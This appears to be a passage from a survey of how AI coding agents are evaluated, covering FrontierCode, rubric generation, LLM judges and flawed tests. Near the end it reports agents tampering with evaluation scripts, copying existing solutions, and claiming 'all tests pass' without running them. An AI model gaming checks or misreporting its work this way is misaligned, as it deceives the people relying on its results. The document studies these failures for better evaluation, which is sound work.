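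METR's method is also hard to repeat because it requires persuading busy maintainers to read hundreds of patches, and newer models are out by the time they finish. The alternative is for maintainers to write down their standards once, so that a program can apply them to any number of patches.

### FrontierCode and its grading

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, took this approach with FrontierCode. More than 20 maintainers built tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes an earlier version, in which an agent gets a copy of the project and one issue to resolve on its own.

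The grading combines several kinds of check, which Lu and colleagues set out for the first version:

| What the check covers | How it works |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Hidden tests run on the changed project |
| Existing features, build and formatting | The project's own commands run and must finish without errors |
| The agent's own tests | These run on the original, unfixed code, where they must fail |
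| Scope | A program checks which files changed and by how much, sometimes with help from a language model |
| Code quality | A language model reviews the change against the maintainer's written instructions |

The third check is that a test the agent writes for its bug fix must fail on the code that still has the bug, because a test that passes there can't detect the bug. For open-ended tasks, a language model may first adapt the hidden tests to the function names or error messages in the agent's solution. OpenAI notes that tests that come with a particular change are often too strict for any other solution, so without this step good solutions would fail for trivial reasons.

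The maintainer marks each criterion as a blocker or a non-blocker. A blocker is anything that would stop the maintainer from merging the change, and a patch that fails even one scores zero. A patch that clears them all earns the weighted share of the criteria it passes. (Gates and weights of this kind are common in rubrics and have problems of their own.)

Blockers can cover style as well as behaviour. Claude Opus 4.8's patch for the `LOG_WARNING` task worked but failed a blocker that didn't concern behaviour. A style fault can count as heavily as a crash if the maintainer considers it serious enough. Readability and type safety are usually non-blockers, so a patch that neglects them loses marks but can still pass.

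### FrontierCode 2.0

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, released on October 27, 2026, largely keeps this method but makes the tasks harder. Its reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines on average than those in version 1.1, and the tasks have 43% more blocking criteria. In 80% of tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project originally merged, often because reviewers found faults in the original.

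The new emphasis is on what Cognition calls thoroughness, meaning correctness that the request implies but doesn't state. For example, a user might report a bug in one part of the code when a closely related part has the same bug. A patch that fixes only the reported bug does what the user literally asked and may pass a test written for that report, but a careful engineer would have fixed both.

Unlike SWE-IF, where the prompt states every rule, FrontierCode gives the agent general guidelines on testing and formatting, and the agent must work out much of the rest from the project, such as which existing helper to reuse. A model could do well on one test and badly on the other.

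| Model, at its best setting | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

Claude Fable 5.2 has since scored 49.1%, in the comparison published in November with Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Its lead over Opus 5.5 is small enough that some of it could come from differences in how the two companies ran the test. Epoch AI notes that the agent software already varied between models in version 1.1.

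The harder version separates the models much more clearly. Kimi K3 was about 10 points behind Opus 5.5 on version 1.1 and is nearly 28 behind on 2.0, while SWE-2 drops from third to fifth among these six. But Cognition changed task size and the strictness of the criteria at the same time, so we can't tell from the scores which change widened the gaps more.

A patch that fails one blocker scores zero, so a score of 45.5% probably combines many zeros with some quite high marks. It doesn't show what share of a maintainer's standards a typical patch meets, and it isn't directly comparable to METR's merge rate, which simply counts accepted changes.

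The score also can't be split into correctness and style. A zero could come from a broken feature, a missed second copy of a bug or an unwelcome change to an unrelated file, and all three look the same in the average. Since the thoroughness criteria are about correctness, version 2.0 may be harder mainly because models still get subtle behaviour wrong, and less because of style.

FrontierCode also predicts what a maintainer would do, whereas METR asked maintainers directly. METR's baseline of human-written fixes showed how unevenly real reviewers apply their standards, and a written rubric removes much of that variation. This makes the scores repeatable, but it may also cause code to be rejected over one maintainer's firm preference when a colleague would have accepted it. Outsiders can't easily check how often this happens, because Lu and colleagues kept the tasks private so that models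 couldn't learn the answers.

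## Writing the criteria

The maintainers who write FrontierCode's criteria know their projects well and spend over 40 hours on each task. That is too much work to repeat for thousands of one-sentence requests from strangers, such as "build a book review page with star ratings and a genre filter". These requests need a quicker procedure, and in most recent work a language model carries out at least part of it.

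### From a request to a list of checks

The published methods differ in detail, but a reasonable procedure drawn from them has six steps.

1. Write down what the request states. Here that is book reviews, star ratings and a genre filter.
2. Add what it implies. A visitor who has picked "mystery" will want a way back to the full list, though the request doesn't mention one.
3. Split the items until each is a single thing that a judge can check. "The filter works well" becomes "choosing a genre leaves only books of that genre in the list".
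4. Strike out anything that a good answer could fail. "The genre menu is a dropdown" has to go, because a row of buttons would do just as well.
5. Decide what evidence settles each item, such as the source, a screenshot or the running page.
6. Have two people try the list separately on some real outputs, and rewrite whatever they disagree about.

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had annotators write their rubrics before seeing any answers, since someone who already has a favourite could easily write criteria that suit it. The annotators also looked for unstated requirements, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people.

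The last step can take several rounds. In *Trace2Eval*, Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) used one general rubric for every coding task, with 11 qualities scored 0, 1 or 2. Accuracy counts for 50% of the total, code quality for 35% and user experience for 15%. They revised the description of each score until human raters agreed well, then gave the rubric to a judge model. The model's scores didn't match the human ones closely enough, so they had to rewrite the descriptions for the model to specify the evidence required for each score and the boundaries between scores.

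People wrote that rubric, which is general and scored on a scale. WebDevJudge instead uses a new set of yes-or-no checks for each request, mostly written by a model.

### WebDevJudge's rubric tree

WebDevJudge is a set of 654 pairs of web pages with human preference labels, built for testing LLM judges. Li and colleagues started with 10,501 votes from WebDev Arena and dropped repeated requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro then scored the remaining requests for clarity and for how much interaction they called for. Li and colleagues kept only requests that implied several interactions, so the set leans toward pages that people have to operate. After removing pages that wouldn't run, they sampled 700 of the 1,713 remaining pairs and discarded 46 of those during labelling.

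For each request, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rubric tree, following a hand-written example. The tree has a branch for intention (what the page is for), one for static quality (what a visitor sees before touching anything) and one for dynamic behaviour (what happens when somebody uses it). The branches divide into smaller parts until they reach the leaves, each of which is a yes-or-no test. A short tree for the book review page might look like this:

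```
Book review page
├─ Intention
│  ├─ The page presents reviews of books
│  └─ A visitor can narrow the books by genre
├─ Static quality
│  ├─ Each book
│  │  ├─ has a title
│  │  ├─ has a written review
│  │  └─ has a rating out of five stars
│  └─ The genre menu
│     ├─ is on the page
│     └─ names at least two genres
└─ Dynamic behaviour
   ├─ Basic
   │  └─ A visitor can select a genre
   └─ Complex
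      ├─ Selecting a genre leaves only books of that genre
      └─ Clearing the selection brings back every book
```

Candidate A, the plain page that works, passes all ten leaves. Candidate B, the attractive page with the broken filter, fails the second leaf under intention and the first under "complex". It passes the last leaf by accident, because it always shows every book.

When a model applies the tree, Li and colleagues give the pass rates of the three branches weights of 1, 3 and 2. B would score

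$$\frac{1 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} + 3 \cdot 1 + 2 \cdot \tfrac{2}{3}}{6} \approx 81\%$$

against 100% for A. But suppose the tree had four more static leaves about book covers and colours, and A failed them all. A would drop to 78% and lose, although the request mentions neither covers nor colours.

Real trees are larger, with an average of 29.9 leaves, over half of them static. Writing one by hand takes about 20 minutes, not counting research into the subject. When the request referred to a real application, the generated trees were often very good and sometimes more detailed than human-written ones. For vaguer requests, some leaves were too broad or too specific.

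### Better judgment or shared rules

The two experts relabelled 100 of the original pairs without a tree and agreed 65.0% of the time. Li and colleagues then wrote trees by hand for 50 pairs, and a third annotator labelled the same 50 using generated trees.

| Agreement between raters | No tree | Human-written tree | Generated tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ties | 65.0% | 92.0% | 90.0% |
| Without ties | 91.3% | 95.5% | 95.1% |

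With 50 pairs, 92% and 90% differ by one pair, so the generated trees seem to have worked about as well for these raters as the human ones.

Most of the improvement comes from ties. Even without a tree, the experts agreed on the better page 91.3% of the time when ties were excluded, so most of their disagreements were about whether the difference was big enough to matter. The guidelines that came with the trees settle many of these cases. Working features normally outrank good looks, and raters should state a preference if they see any important difference and use the tree to decide hard cases. Two people who follow these rules will agree more often even if the rules are bad. For example, someone who preferred B because they wanted a mock-up for a client meeting would be overruled.

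The raters were also two of the paper's authors, who presumably understood the rules in the same way. A better test of the trees would be whether labels made with them match new users' choices, but the paper gives no figure for that.

In a Google study, *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2025), three engineers judged whether 52 AI-written patches were valid fixes for five bugs. All the patches made the failing test pass. Each engineer wrote a rubric for each bug, then used it to judge the patches.

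The study measures agreement with kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement rate and p_e is the rate expected by chance. If two raters each call half of the patches valid, they agree on about half by chance, so an agreement rate of 80% gives a kappa of 0.6.

The three engineers reached a kappa of only 0.31 when each used their own rubric. Each then judged the same patches again with a colleague's rubric, and the kappa between their new and earlier verdicts was between 0.35 and 0.49. When two engineers used the same rubric, their kappa was between 0.53 and 0.84. So every pair of engineers with a shared rubric agreed more than any one engineer agreed with their own earlier verdicts after switching rubrics.

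This evidence covers only five bugs, but it suggests that shared rules produce most of the agreement. The agreement is still useful, because nobody can test a judge against labels that depend on who did the labelling. But a WebDevJudge label records which page is better by a particular set of rules, and some users would choose differently.

### Yes-or-no items and five-point scales

Li and colleagues also varied the guidance for model judges. Some judges received no criteria. Others scored 13 general criteria, such as "aesthetic appeal" and "error handling", from 1 to 5. A third group received the tree for the request. Eight models from 2024 and 2025 have published results with both kinds of criteria. Leaving out the pairs that people called a tie, their average agreement with the human labels was:

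| | Five-point scale | Yes-or-no tree |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise judging | 64.4% | 74.1% |
| Pairwise judging | 79.0% | 79.4% |

In pointwise judging, the model that scored lowest with the five-point scale gained most from the tree, rising from 53.4% to 73.4%. All eight models scored between 73% and 75% with the tree. A judge choosing between 3 and 4 for the aesthetic appeal of a single page needs a consistent idea of what a 3 looks like, which these models lacked. Deciding whether the page has a genre menu depends much less on such a standard.

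However, the trees use yes-or-no answers and are also specific to each request, whereas the five-point criteria are the same for every request. We can't tell from these results how much of the ten-point gain comes from yes-or-no answers and how much from better-chosen questions.

In pairwise judging, the choice of criteria made little difference on average, and judges given no criteria did about as well. The judge can compare the two pages with each other, so it has less need of a written standard. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did better without criteria, perhaps because scoring a long list hindered them.

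The raters used these same trees, so if their labels reflected little except the trees' rules, a judge with the tree should have had a clear advantage over one without it. It didn't, so either the models already judged by similar standards or they weren't good at applying the rules.

Some evidence suggests that the judges applied the rules too literally. In one case, the tree called for a rating row labelled "Demonstration", and the page had an equivalent row labelled "Presentation". The human rater accepted it, but both a language model and an interactive judge marked it as missing, even though their instructions said that equivalent features count. Criteria writers can avoid some of these errors by describing an element's purpose instead of its exact wording.

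### Rubrics for a single question

Programming exams offer a simpler way to compare general criteria with specific ones, because teachers have always had to write marking schemes for them. Pathak, Nakka and colleagues (2025), in *Rubric Is All You Need*, collected 150 student submissions to algorithm problems and 80 from an exam in object-oriented programming. Two human graders marked each submission using a rubric written for its question.

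The rubrics for the algorithm problems allow for several methods. For example, the rubric for checking whether two words are anagrams has three alternative lists of steps. One list gives two marks for sorting the letters of both words and two more for comparing the results. The grading model identifies the student's method and then marks the code against the matching list.

Pathak and colleagues compared these rubrics with general ones by correlating the model's marks with the human marks. On the algorithm problems, the specific rubrics did far better (0.825 against 0.562). On the object-oriented exam, they made almost no difference (0.900 against 0.904). Students in that exam filled in a template and mostly wrote similar code, and the grading model had a sample solution to compare it with, so a general rubric was enough. This suggests that specific criteria help most when a problem has many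 possible solutions, as building a web page does.

The human graders had also used the specific rubrics, which gives a model with the same rubric a built-in advantage. This advantage was evidently too small to show in the object-oriented exam, but it may explain part of the gap on the algorithm problems.

A list of methods also covers only those that its author thought of. A student could test for anagrams by giving each letter its own prime number, multiplying the numbers for each word and comparing the products. This method is correct, but it matches none of the three lists. Criteria about results are safer for generated code, where nobody is teaching a method.

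Judging each item separately also caused a problem in the exam. When the model saw the whole rubric at once, its marks were close to the human ones, on average about 8% of the maximum too high. When it saw one item at a time, its marks were too low by 33% of the maximum, or about 11.5 marks out of 35. Pathak and colleagues explain that a model given only one item tends to give zero unless the code satisfies it completely. They used GPT-4o mini, which was inexpensive even in 2025, and a stronger model might be less harsh.

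### A model's draft and a human editor

Writing a specific rubric for every bug takes experts a long time, so Shi and colleagues at Google had Gemini 2.5 Pro draft each one. The model received the bug report and the real fix, and filled in a template with the cause of the bug, the requirements for a valid fix, and examples of acceptable and unacceptable solutions. One developer then corrected the draft, and a second checked the corrections.

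The developers changed 44 of the 50 drafts. The median edit was 14% of the draft's length, and no draft needed a complete rewrite. They deleted material from 39 drafts but added something to only three. The most common fault, in 31 drafts, was a needless requirement, such as requiring the patch to include new tests. Ten drafts followed the real fix so closely that they would have excluded other correct solutions, and nine contained errors such as a wrong diagnosis of the bug.

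Shi and colleagues then gave a judge 115 patches that all passed the test for the bug, and compared its verdicts with the consensus of three people. The second column of results covers the 81 patches on which all three people agreed from the start.

| What the judge received | Kappa, all 115 patches | Kappa, 81 undisputed patches |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected rubric | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Uncorrected draft | 0.38 | 0.52 |
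| Draft written without the template | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| The real fix and no rubric | 0.39 | 0.44 |

The judge accepted 66% of the valid patches with the draft rubrics and 93% with the corrected ones. Deleting needless requirements probably explains most of the increase. The corrections did less to keep the judge from accepting bad patches, since about a third of all the patches it accepted were still invalid according to the human consensus.

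The people who set the consensus had used the corrected rubrics, so the judge given those rubrics was again working from the same rules as they were. This may explain some of the draft's disadvantage, but a wrong diagnosis of a bug would mislead a judge whatever rules they had used.

Even a corrected rubric can contain requirements that are matters of taste. The paper's sample rubric, for a bug involving a variable with no starting value, states which value the variable needs, which is essential, but also requires the programmer to set it at the point of declaration. Setting it in every constructor (the code that creates each object) would also fix the bug. Google's developers may have good reasons to insist on the first way, but then the requirement is a style criterion. This matters because the judge rejected 219 of 504 patches that had passed their tests. About 61% of those rejections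 were for breaking a specific requirement in the rubric, and only 27% were for failing to address the cause of the bug.

### Criteria from inside the repository

Google's method needs the real fix and a human editor, and a developer with a new task has no fix yet. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, tried to do without both. At Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, they gave an AI agent the problem description and a copy of the project's repository. The agent searches the files, reads the relevant code and writes a list of yes-or-no items, each with a weight from 1 to 3. The items cover the scope of the edits, the requirements in the description, the integrity of the change (no weakened tests, for example) and its likely behaviour when run. A second model then grades each patch without running anything:

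$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where s is 1 if the patch satisfies an item and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the item's weight.

They tested the rubrics by using them to choose between patches. Two small models each wrote 16 patches for each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the rubrics, GPT-5 graded the patches, and the patch with the highest score became the final answer. The table shows the share of problems that the chosen patch solved, according to the hidden tests.

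| How the patch was chosen | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| By running tests that an agent wrote | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| By similarity to an agent's own fix | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| By a model's direct verdict | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| By the agent's rubric | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

With Qwen3-32B, the rubrics close about 63% of the gap between a random and a perfect choice, and the direct verdict closes 50%. Each figure has a standard error of around two points, so the lead is fairly small, but it appears with both models.

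Rubrics worked better when the model writing them had access to the repository. When Sonnet wrote its rubrics from the problem description alone, the result for Qwen3-32B fell by 4 points, to slightly below that of the direct verdict, while the result for Qwen3-Coder fell by only 1.4. Under one rubric written without access, the judge must check whether the patch "modifies the kbd role implementation file that contains HTML generation logic", and has to guess which file that is. The agent that had read the project named the `KeyboardTransform` class in `transforms.py`.

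The second version is much easier to check, but it would fail a correct patch that solved the problem elsewhere. The team's later summary, *Agentic Rubrics* (2026), lists this over-specification among the method's weaknesses. Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5 review cases in which a patch passed the tests but scored below 0.7. It classed 54% of the failed items as useful, often because the patch had missed the root cause, and 46% as redundant, over-specified or otherwise unhelpful. GPT-5 had also graded the patches, so human reviewers might class fewer of the items as useful.

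Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) addressed this weakness in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* by instructing the agent to write only criteria that any correct implementation could satisfy, and to name a location only if the task requires it. They also hid the weights from the judge so they couldn't influence its verdicts. Across 7,291 patches from 15 coding systems, a patch that passed the tests outscored a failing patch for the same task about 83% of the time. The median cost of a rubric was 25 cents, and grading a patch cost half a cent.

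The new instructions didn't remove the problem entirely, because correct patches that resembled the original fix still scored higher than other correct ones. Gerek and colleagues separate errors in the criteria from errors in the verdicts. Suppose a patch changes how a function is called but leaves the old calls in place, and still gets full marks. If no item covered the old calls, the rubric needs rewriting. If an item did cover them and the judge missed the fault, a better judge might help.

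Repeating the grading reveals little about errors in the criteria. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a coding benchmark with narrow, self-contained rubric items, reports that a judge gave the same verdict in all five runs on 99.2% of 510 items. If an item wrongly penalizes good code, the judge will apply that penalty just as consistently.

### How far generated rubrics fall short

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of the rubric's author by changing only the rubric the judge used. RubricBench has 1,147 pairs of answers, about a quarter of them on coding. Each pair has a human-written rubric of two to ten yes-or-no items. The table shows how often the judge chose the answer that people preferred.

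| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

The human rubrics beat the models' own by 22 to 28 points. On the coding pairs alone, Gemini 3 Flash scored 59.0% with its own rubrics and 88.2% with human ones. This is stronger evidence than the comparison at Google, because the preferences came from existing datasets and the people who wrote the rubrics hadn't seen the answers.

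One coding request shows how a generated rubric can go wrong. A user asked for Java code to convert SQL queries to MongoDB "to handle all the cases", which isn't realistic. The human rubric required the answer to state this and list the queries it supports. The generated rubric instead required a specific library and design pattern that the user hadn't mentioned. Using the generated rubric, the judge preferred an answer that falsely claimed to handle everything over one that acknowledged its limits.

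Writing more criteria didn't help. Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57% however many rubrics it sampled, but reached 75.4% with only two human-written items per pair. The generation method that came closest to the human rubrics recovered 53.8% of their items, and 68.7% of its own items matched no human item. Zhang and colleagues call these unmatched items hallucinations, which is a bit harsh, since a person may have missed a sensible check.

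These results seem to conflict with WebDevJudge, where generated rubric trees worked almost as well as human ones. The main difference is probably who applied them. Li and colleagues used human raters, who could see that a criterion was silly or that a page met it in another way, while a model judge is more likely to apply a bad criterion as written. The pairs in RubricBench are also unusually hard, because Zhang and colleagues favoured cases in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. The gap between generated and human rubrics is likely to be smaller on ordinary pairs.

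The gap between model-written and expert-written rubrics may be closing. *GenRubric* (2026) describes small models trained to write rubrics, whose rubrics agree with expert ones more closely than those from general-purpose models do.

Even with human rubrics, the best judges in RubricBench chose wrongly about 15% of the time. Some of those cases may be debatable, but in others the judge chose an answer despite identifying a failure in it. For example, one rubric required a complete replacement for a function in a program that generates planets. The judge identified that the second answer didn't provide one, but still chose that answer because it explained the problem better.

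## Using test results and program output

Even a well-written criterion is of little use if the judge can't tell whether the code meets it. Suppose the rubric for a shopping page includes "the total covers every item in the basket", and the page uses this function:

```python
def total(prices):
    s = 0
    for i in range(len(prices) - 1):
        s += prices[i]
    return s
```

The loop stops one item early. A hurried reader may miss the `- 1` because the code looks like a familiar loop for adding up a list, but running `total([5, 7, 9])` gives 12 instead of 21.

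### How well judges read code

Researchers create faults like this by making one small change to a correct program, and they call the result a mutant. *Semantic vs. Structural Signals* (Fedrushkov, He and colleagues, 2026) used mutants to compare two ways of assessing code without running it: an ordinary LLM judge and log-probability, which measures how predictable the code's text is to a language model. The extra `- 1` is less predictable than the usual loop, so it should lower the log-probability.

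The judges, especially the larger ones, did well on generated code but failed to distinguish correct solutions from minimal mutants. Log-probability consistently ranked correct programs above their mutants but was worse at assessing generated code, presumably because ordinary-looking code can still solve the wrong problem.

*Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code* (2026) may help explain why judges miss mutants. GPT-4 summarized 150 mutants of human-written programs and detected the change in only 74. In some of the others, it described the standard algorithm, which the code no longer followed.

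Models newer than GPT-4 seem much better at this. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had 12 models review circuit designs written in Verilog, giving each model the specification and one design that was either correct or faulty. On 42 designs, the models together missed 9 of 504 mutants (designs with a fault inserted on purpose) and 28 of 504 real bugs, most of which came from code-writing models. Mahmud suggests that real bugs are harder to catch because they sit in code that a model generated to look right, whereas a mutant changes a single visible token.

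However, a judge that rejects nearly everything will also catch nearly every bug. On the main set of 114 pairs, GPT-4.1 missed 1.8% of the bugs but rejected 58.8% of the correct designs. The 12 models together rejected correct designs 325 times and missed bugs 59 times. They misapplied rules of the language, for instance, or invented requirements that weren't in the specification. Claude Haiku 5.5 missed 3.5% of the bugs and rejected only 1.8% of the correct designs, so the best current judges can review short, well-specified code quite reliably without running it.

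Catching small defects is also a somewhat separate skill from judging whole programs. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation*, Amin, Watanobe and colleagues (2026) put single defects, such as a loop that stops one item early, into programs that a contest had accepted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was better than Gemini 2.5 Pro at telling these defects from harmless edits, but the two were statistically indistinguishable at predicting which of 517 real submissions the contest had accepted. All four judges predicted much better with the full problem statement than in an earlier run, when they had only the problem's identifier and so didn't know what the code was for.

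Asking a judge to explain its verdict can make it reject more correct code. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found that five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, often rejected correct Python functions, and that their error rates rose when the prompt also required an explanation and a fix. Mahmud seems to have found the opposite, since asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the accuracy of three weaker models by 11 to 16 points. The difference is probably due to order, because Jin and Chen's longest prompt puts the verdict first, while Mahmud's puts the reasoning first. When Mahmud kept the verdict first and added an instruction to trace the logic, accuracy fell by about a point.

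Some judges approve code that can't run. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026) tested Qwen-2.5-72B, a 2024 model, as a judge of Python answers from a smaller model whose output had deteriorated for unknown reasons. Two-thirds of the answers had invalid syntax, usually a stray closing bracket, and the judge approved 61% of those. With 128 attempts per problem, it accepted at least one answer on 96% of the problems. Also requiring answers to pass Python's syntax check, which involves no tests and doesn't run the code, cut this to 67%.

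The figure from execution tests, 28%, is too low because many of the problems don't state the function name that their tests expect. When Fetanat supplied the names in a separate run with an undamaged model, its score on those problems rose from 12% to 79%.

### Voting on programs that run

People also find it hard to judge code by reading it, so BigCodeArena, a site built by Zhuo and colleagues, lets voters see both programs run. The site opened in February 2025 with ten models, including o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. It supports ten programming languages and eight environments, such as React for web pages, PyGame for games and Mermaid for diagrams.

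The site extracts the code from each model's answer, installs the libraries it needs and runs it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do little harm. It shows the two results only when both are ready, so that users don't favour the faster model.

The conversations came from more than 500 internet addresses. Zhuo and colleagues also recruited 15 volunteers with programming experience, so the 4,731 usable votes didn't all come from casual visitors. o3-mini and o1-mini ranked highest. The ten models are long out of date, but the votes are still useful for testing judges.

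### Judging with and without the output

BigCodeReward tests whether seeing a program's output helps a judge predict users' votes. The judge receives all the user's requests in a conversation and each model's final answer, then predicts whether the user voted for A, B or a tie. It predicts once from the code alone and once with the output added, which may include text logs, screenshots and plots. The table shows how often four of the 15 judges matched the users' votes, first without the output and then with it.

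| Task | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | InternVL3-78B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web design | 59.1 → 62.4% | 57.7 → 65.0% | 61.6 → 65.8% | 60.0 → 42.9% |
| Games | 58.1 → 66.2% | 57.3 → 65.4% | 58.8 → 68.8% | 60.0 → 47.0% |
| Creative coding | 64.5 → 67.4% | 67.1 → 72.1% | 67.1 → 71.6% | 65.5 → 45.0% |
| Diagrams | 55.0 → 71.8% | 55.7 → 69.8% | 56.4 → 76.5% | 49.7 → 39.2% |
| Scientific computing | 52.7 → 59.9% | 53.3 → 63.0% | 57.4 → 63.7% | 54.8 → 46.6% |
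| Problem solving | 52.0 → 57.9% | 43.8 → 57.5% | 52.2 → 63.1% | 50.7 → 54.5% |
| All tasks | 56.7 → 62.3% | 54.6 → 63.8% | 58.7 → 66.2% | 57.3 → 46.8% |

Thirteen of the 15 judges improved overall. Their average gain was 13.7 points on diagrams, 6.9 on scientific computing, 6.8 on problem solving, 5.4 on games, 3.4 on web design and 2.9 on creative coding. The gains were largest on diagrams, as Zhuo and colleagues write. But nine of the 13 judges gained more on problem solving than on games, although Zhuo and colleagues describe the gains on games as larger.

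The large gain on diagrams makes sense because it is hard to picture a diagram from the text commands that draw it. Judging by the percentages, there were only about 150 diagram pairs, but the gain appears with all 13 judges. For problem solving, the output is often a printed answer that a judge can check directly. A web page is harder to assess this way because the judges saw only the page as it first loaded. In the book review example, that screenshot would show candidate B's attractive genre menu but not that the filter is broken.

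The two judges that got worse were both versions of InternVL3. Each did worse on five of the six task types but better on problem solving, where the output is mostly text, so the images probably caused the decline. Anyone who plans to give a judge more evidence should first check that the judge can use it.

The voters had seen the programs run, so the output gives a judge some of the information they used. Part of the gain may come from that shared information rather than from the judge assessing the code better. Even so, the best judge disagreed with about a third of the votes.

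Zhuo and colleagues nevertheless used a judge of this kind in place of voters. In AutoCodeArena, Claude 3.7 Sonnet compares the output of two programs for each of 600 requests, one written by the model under test and the other by GPT-4.1. GPT-5 ranked first. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had matched only 62% of the human votes, so the ranking relies on its errors averaging out over many comparisons, which won't happen if the judge systematically favours some models.

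### When the tests are wrong

A log records what a program did, while a test result also depends on somebody's idea of what it should have done. That idea can be wrong in several ways, which the `total` function can illustrate:

| Fault in the test | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Too narrow | The test calls `cart_total`, a name that the request never gave | Correct code fails |
| Too wide | The test expects sales tax, which nobody asked for | Correct code fails |
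| Too thin | The test tries only an empty basket, where the total is 0 | The broken loop passes |

In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems. They found tests that were too narrow in 35.5% of the problems, tests that were too wide in 18.8%, and other faults in 5.1%. In total, about 82 problems were flawed, or at least 16% of the benchmark's 500.

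One overly wide test came from a change to SymPy, a mathematics library for Python. The change fixed three issues in the function `nthroot_mod`, and its tests cover all three. The problem description mentions only one of them, so models often fixed only that issue and failed the tests.

Passing an unfair test can even be a bad sign, because the model may have done it partly from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible to solve from the description. In one of them, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes.

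The audit began with problems that a model kept failing, so it was unlikely to find tests that let bad code pass. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) gives an example of such tests from HumanEval. Problem 18 is to count how many times one string occurs inside another, but the tests never search for an empty string, so a program that fails only on that input will pass. In other cases, the request is incomplete. One problem in MBPP, another set of Python exercises, calls for a function that merges three dictionaries but doesn't specify which value to keep when they share a key.

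The software that runs the tests can also cause false failures. Mahmud found that in six of the initial 120 pairs of designs, the "buggy" design was equivalent to the correct one and failed only because of how the simulator handled timing. The judges had been right to accept these six designs, which accounted for half of the bugs they had apparently missed.

### Checking whether the tests match the request

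*The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes a judge that Alibaba's Qwen team built to look for such faults. The judge is an agent that can search the project, run commands and read the tests. It checks whether the instructions are clear enough to work from and whether the tests match them.

The team compared the judge's answers with human labels using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of judge-approved tasks that people had also approved, and recall is the share of human-approved tasks that the judge also approved. The best F1 was 94.67 on the question about clear instructions and 81.19 on the question about matching tests. The second question is harder because the judge has to read the test code to work out what it covers.

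The judge scored 81.19 when it was also given the reference fix and 78.72 without it. The percentages imply that people had approved the tests of only 47 tasks. With the fix, the judge recognized 41 of these instead of 37, but it also approved 13 tasks with bad tests instead of 10. Someone who mainly wants to keep bad tests out may be better off withholding the fix from the judge.

The team also found that tasks a Qwen model never solved were much more likely to be low quality. If every candidate fails the same test, the test is worth checking for errors before marking the candidates down.

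Tests also don't show how an agent produced its code, because they check only the finished result. In the Qwen team's training data, agents retrieved an existing solution in about 4% of attempts, and those attempts passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall. Agents tampered with the evaluation scripts in another 8%. A judge needs a record of the agent's actions to catch this behavior. After the team began monitoring agents' actions and filtered out bad tasks, the share of attempts that passed in these ways fell from 28.57% to 0.56%.

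### What to give the judge

When a test fails, the judge needs the input, the expected result, the actual result and any error message to assess the test as well as the code. For example, "`total([5, 7, 9])` should be 21 but is 12" points to a real bug, whereas "cannot import `cart_total`" suggests that the test assumed a name that the code doesn't use.

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) uses GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 as judges to classify agents' attempts at engineering simulations. Each judge receives the request, a record of the agent's actions, its code, a reference implementation and the test results, but not the name of the model that wrote the code. The judges must distinguish tests that the agent ran from tests that it only planned, and the agent's own checks from the independent evaluation. This matters because an agent may report that "all tests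 pass" when it has run none, or only tests that it wrote to suit its own code.

An execution trace goes into more detail by recording the program's state line by line. A full trace soon becomes too long to be useful, so the method in *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) shows variables only when their values change. A trace of `total` in this style might be:

```
total([5, 7, 9])
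  s = 0
  i = 0, s = 5
  i = 1, s = 12
  return 12
```

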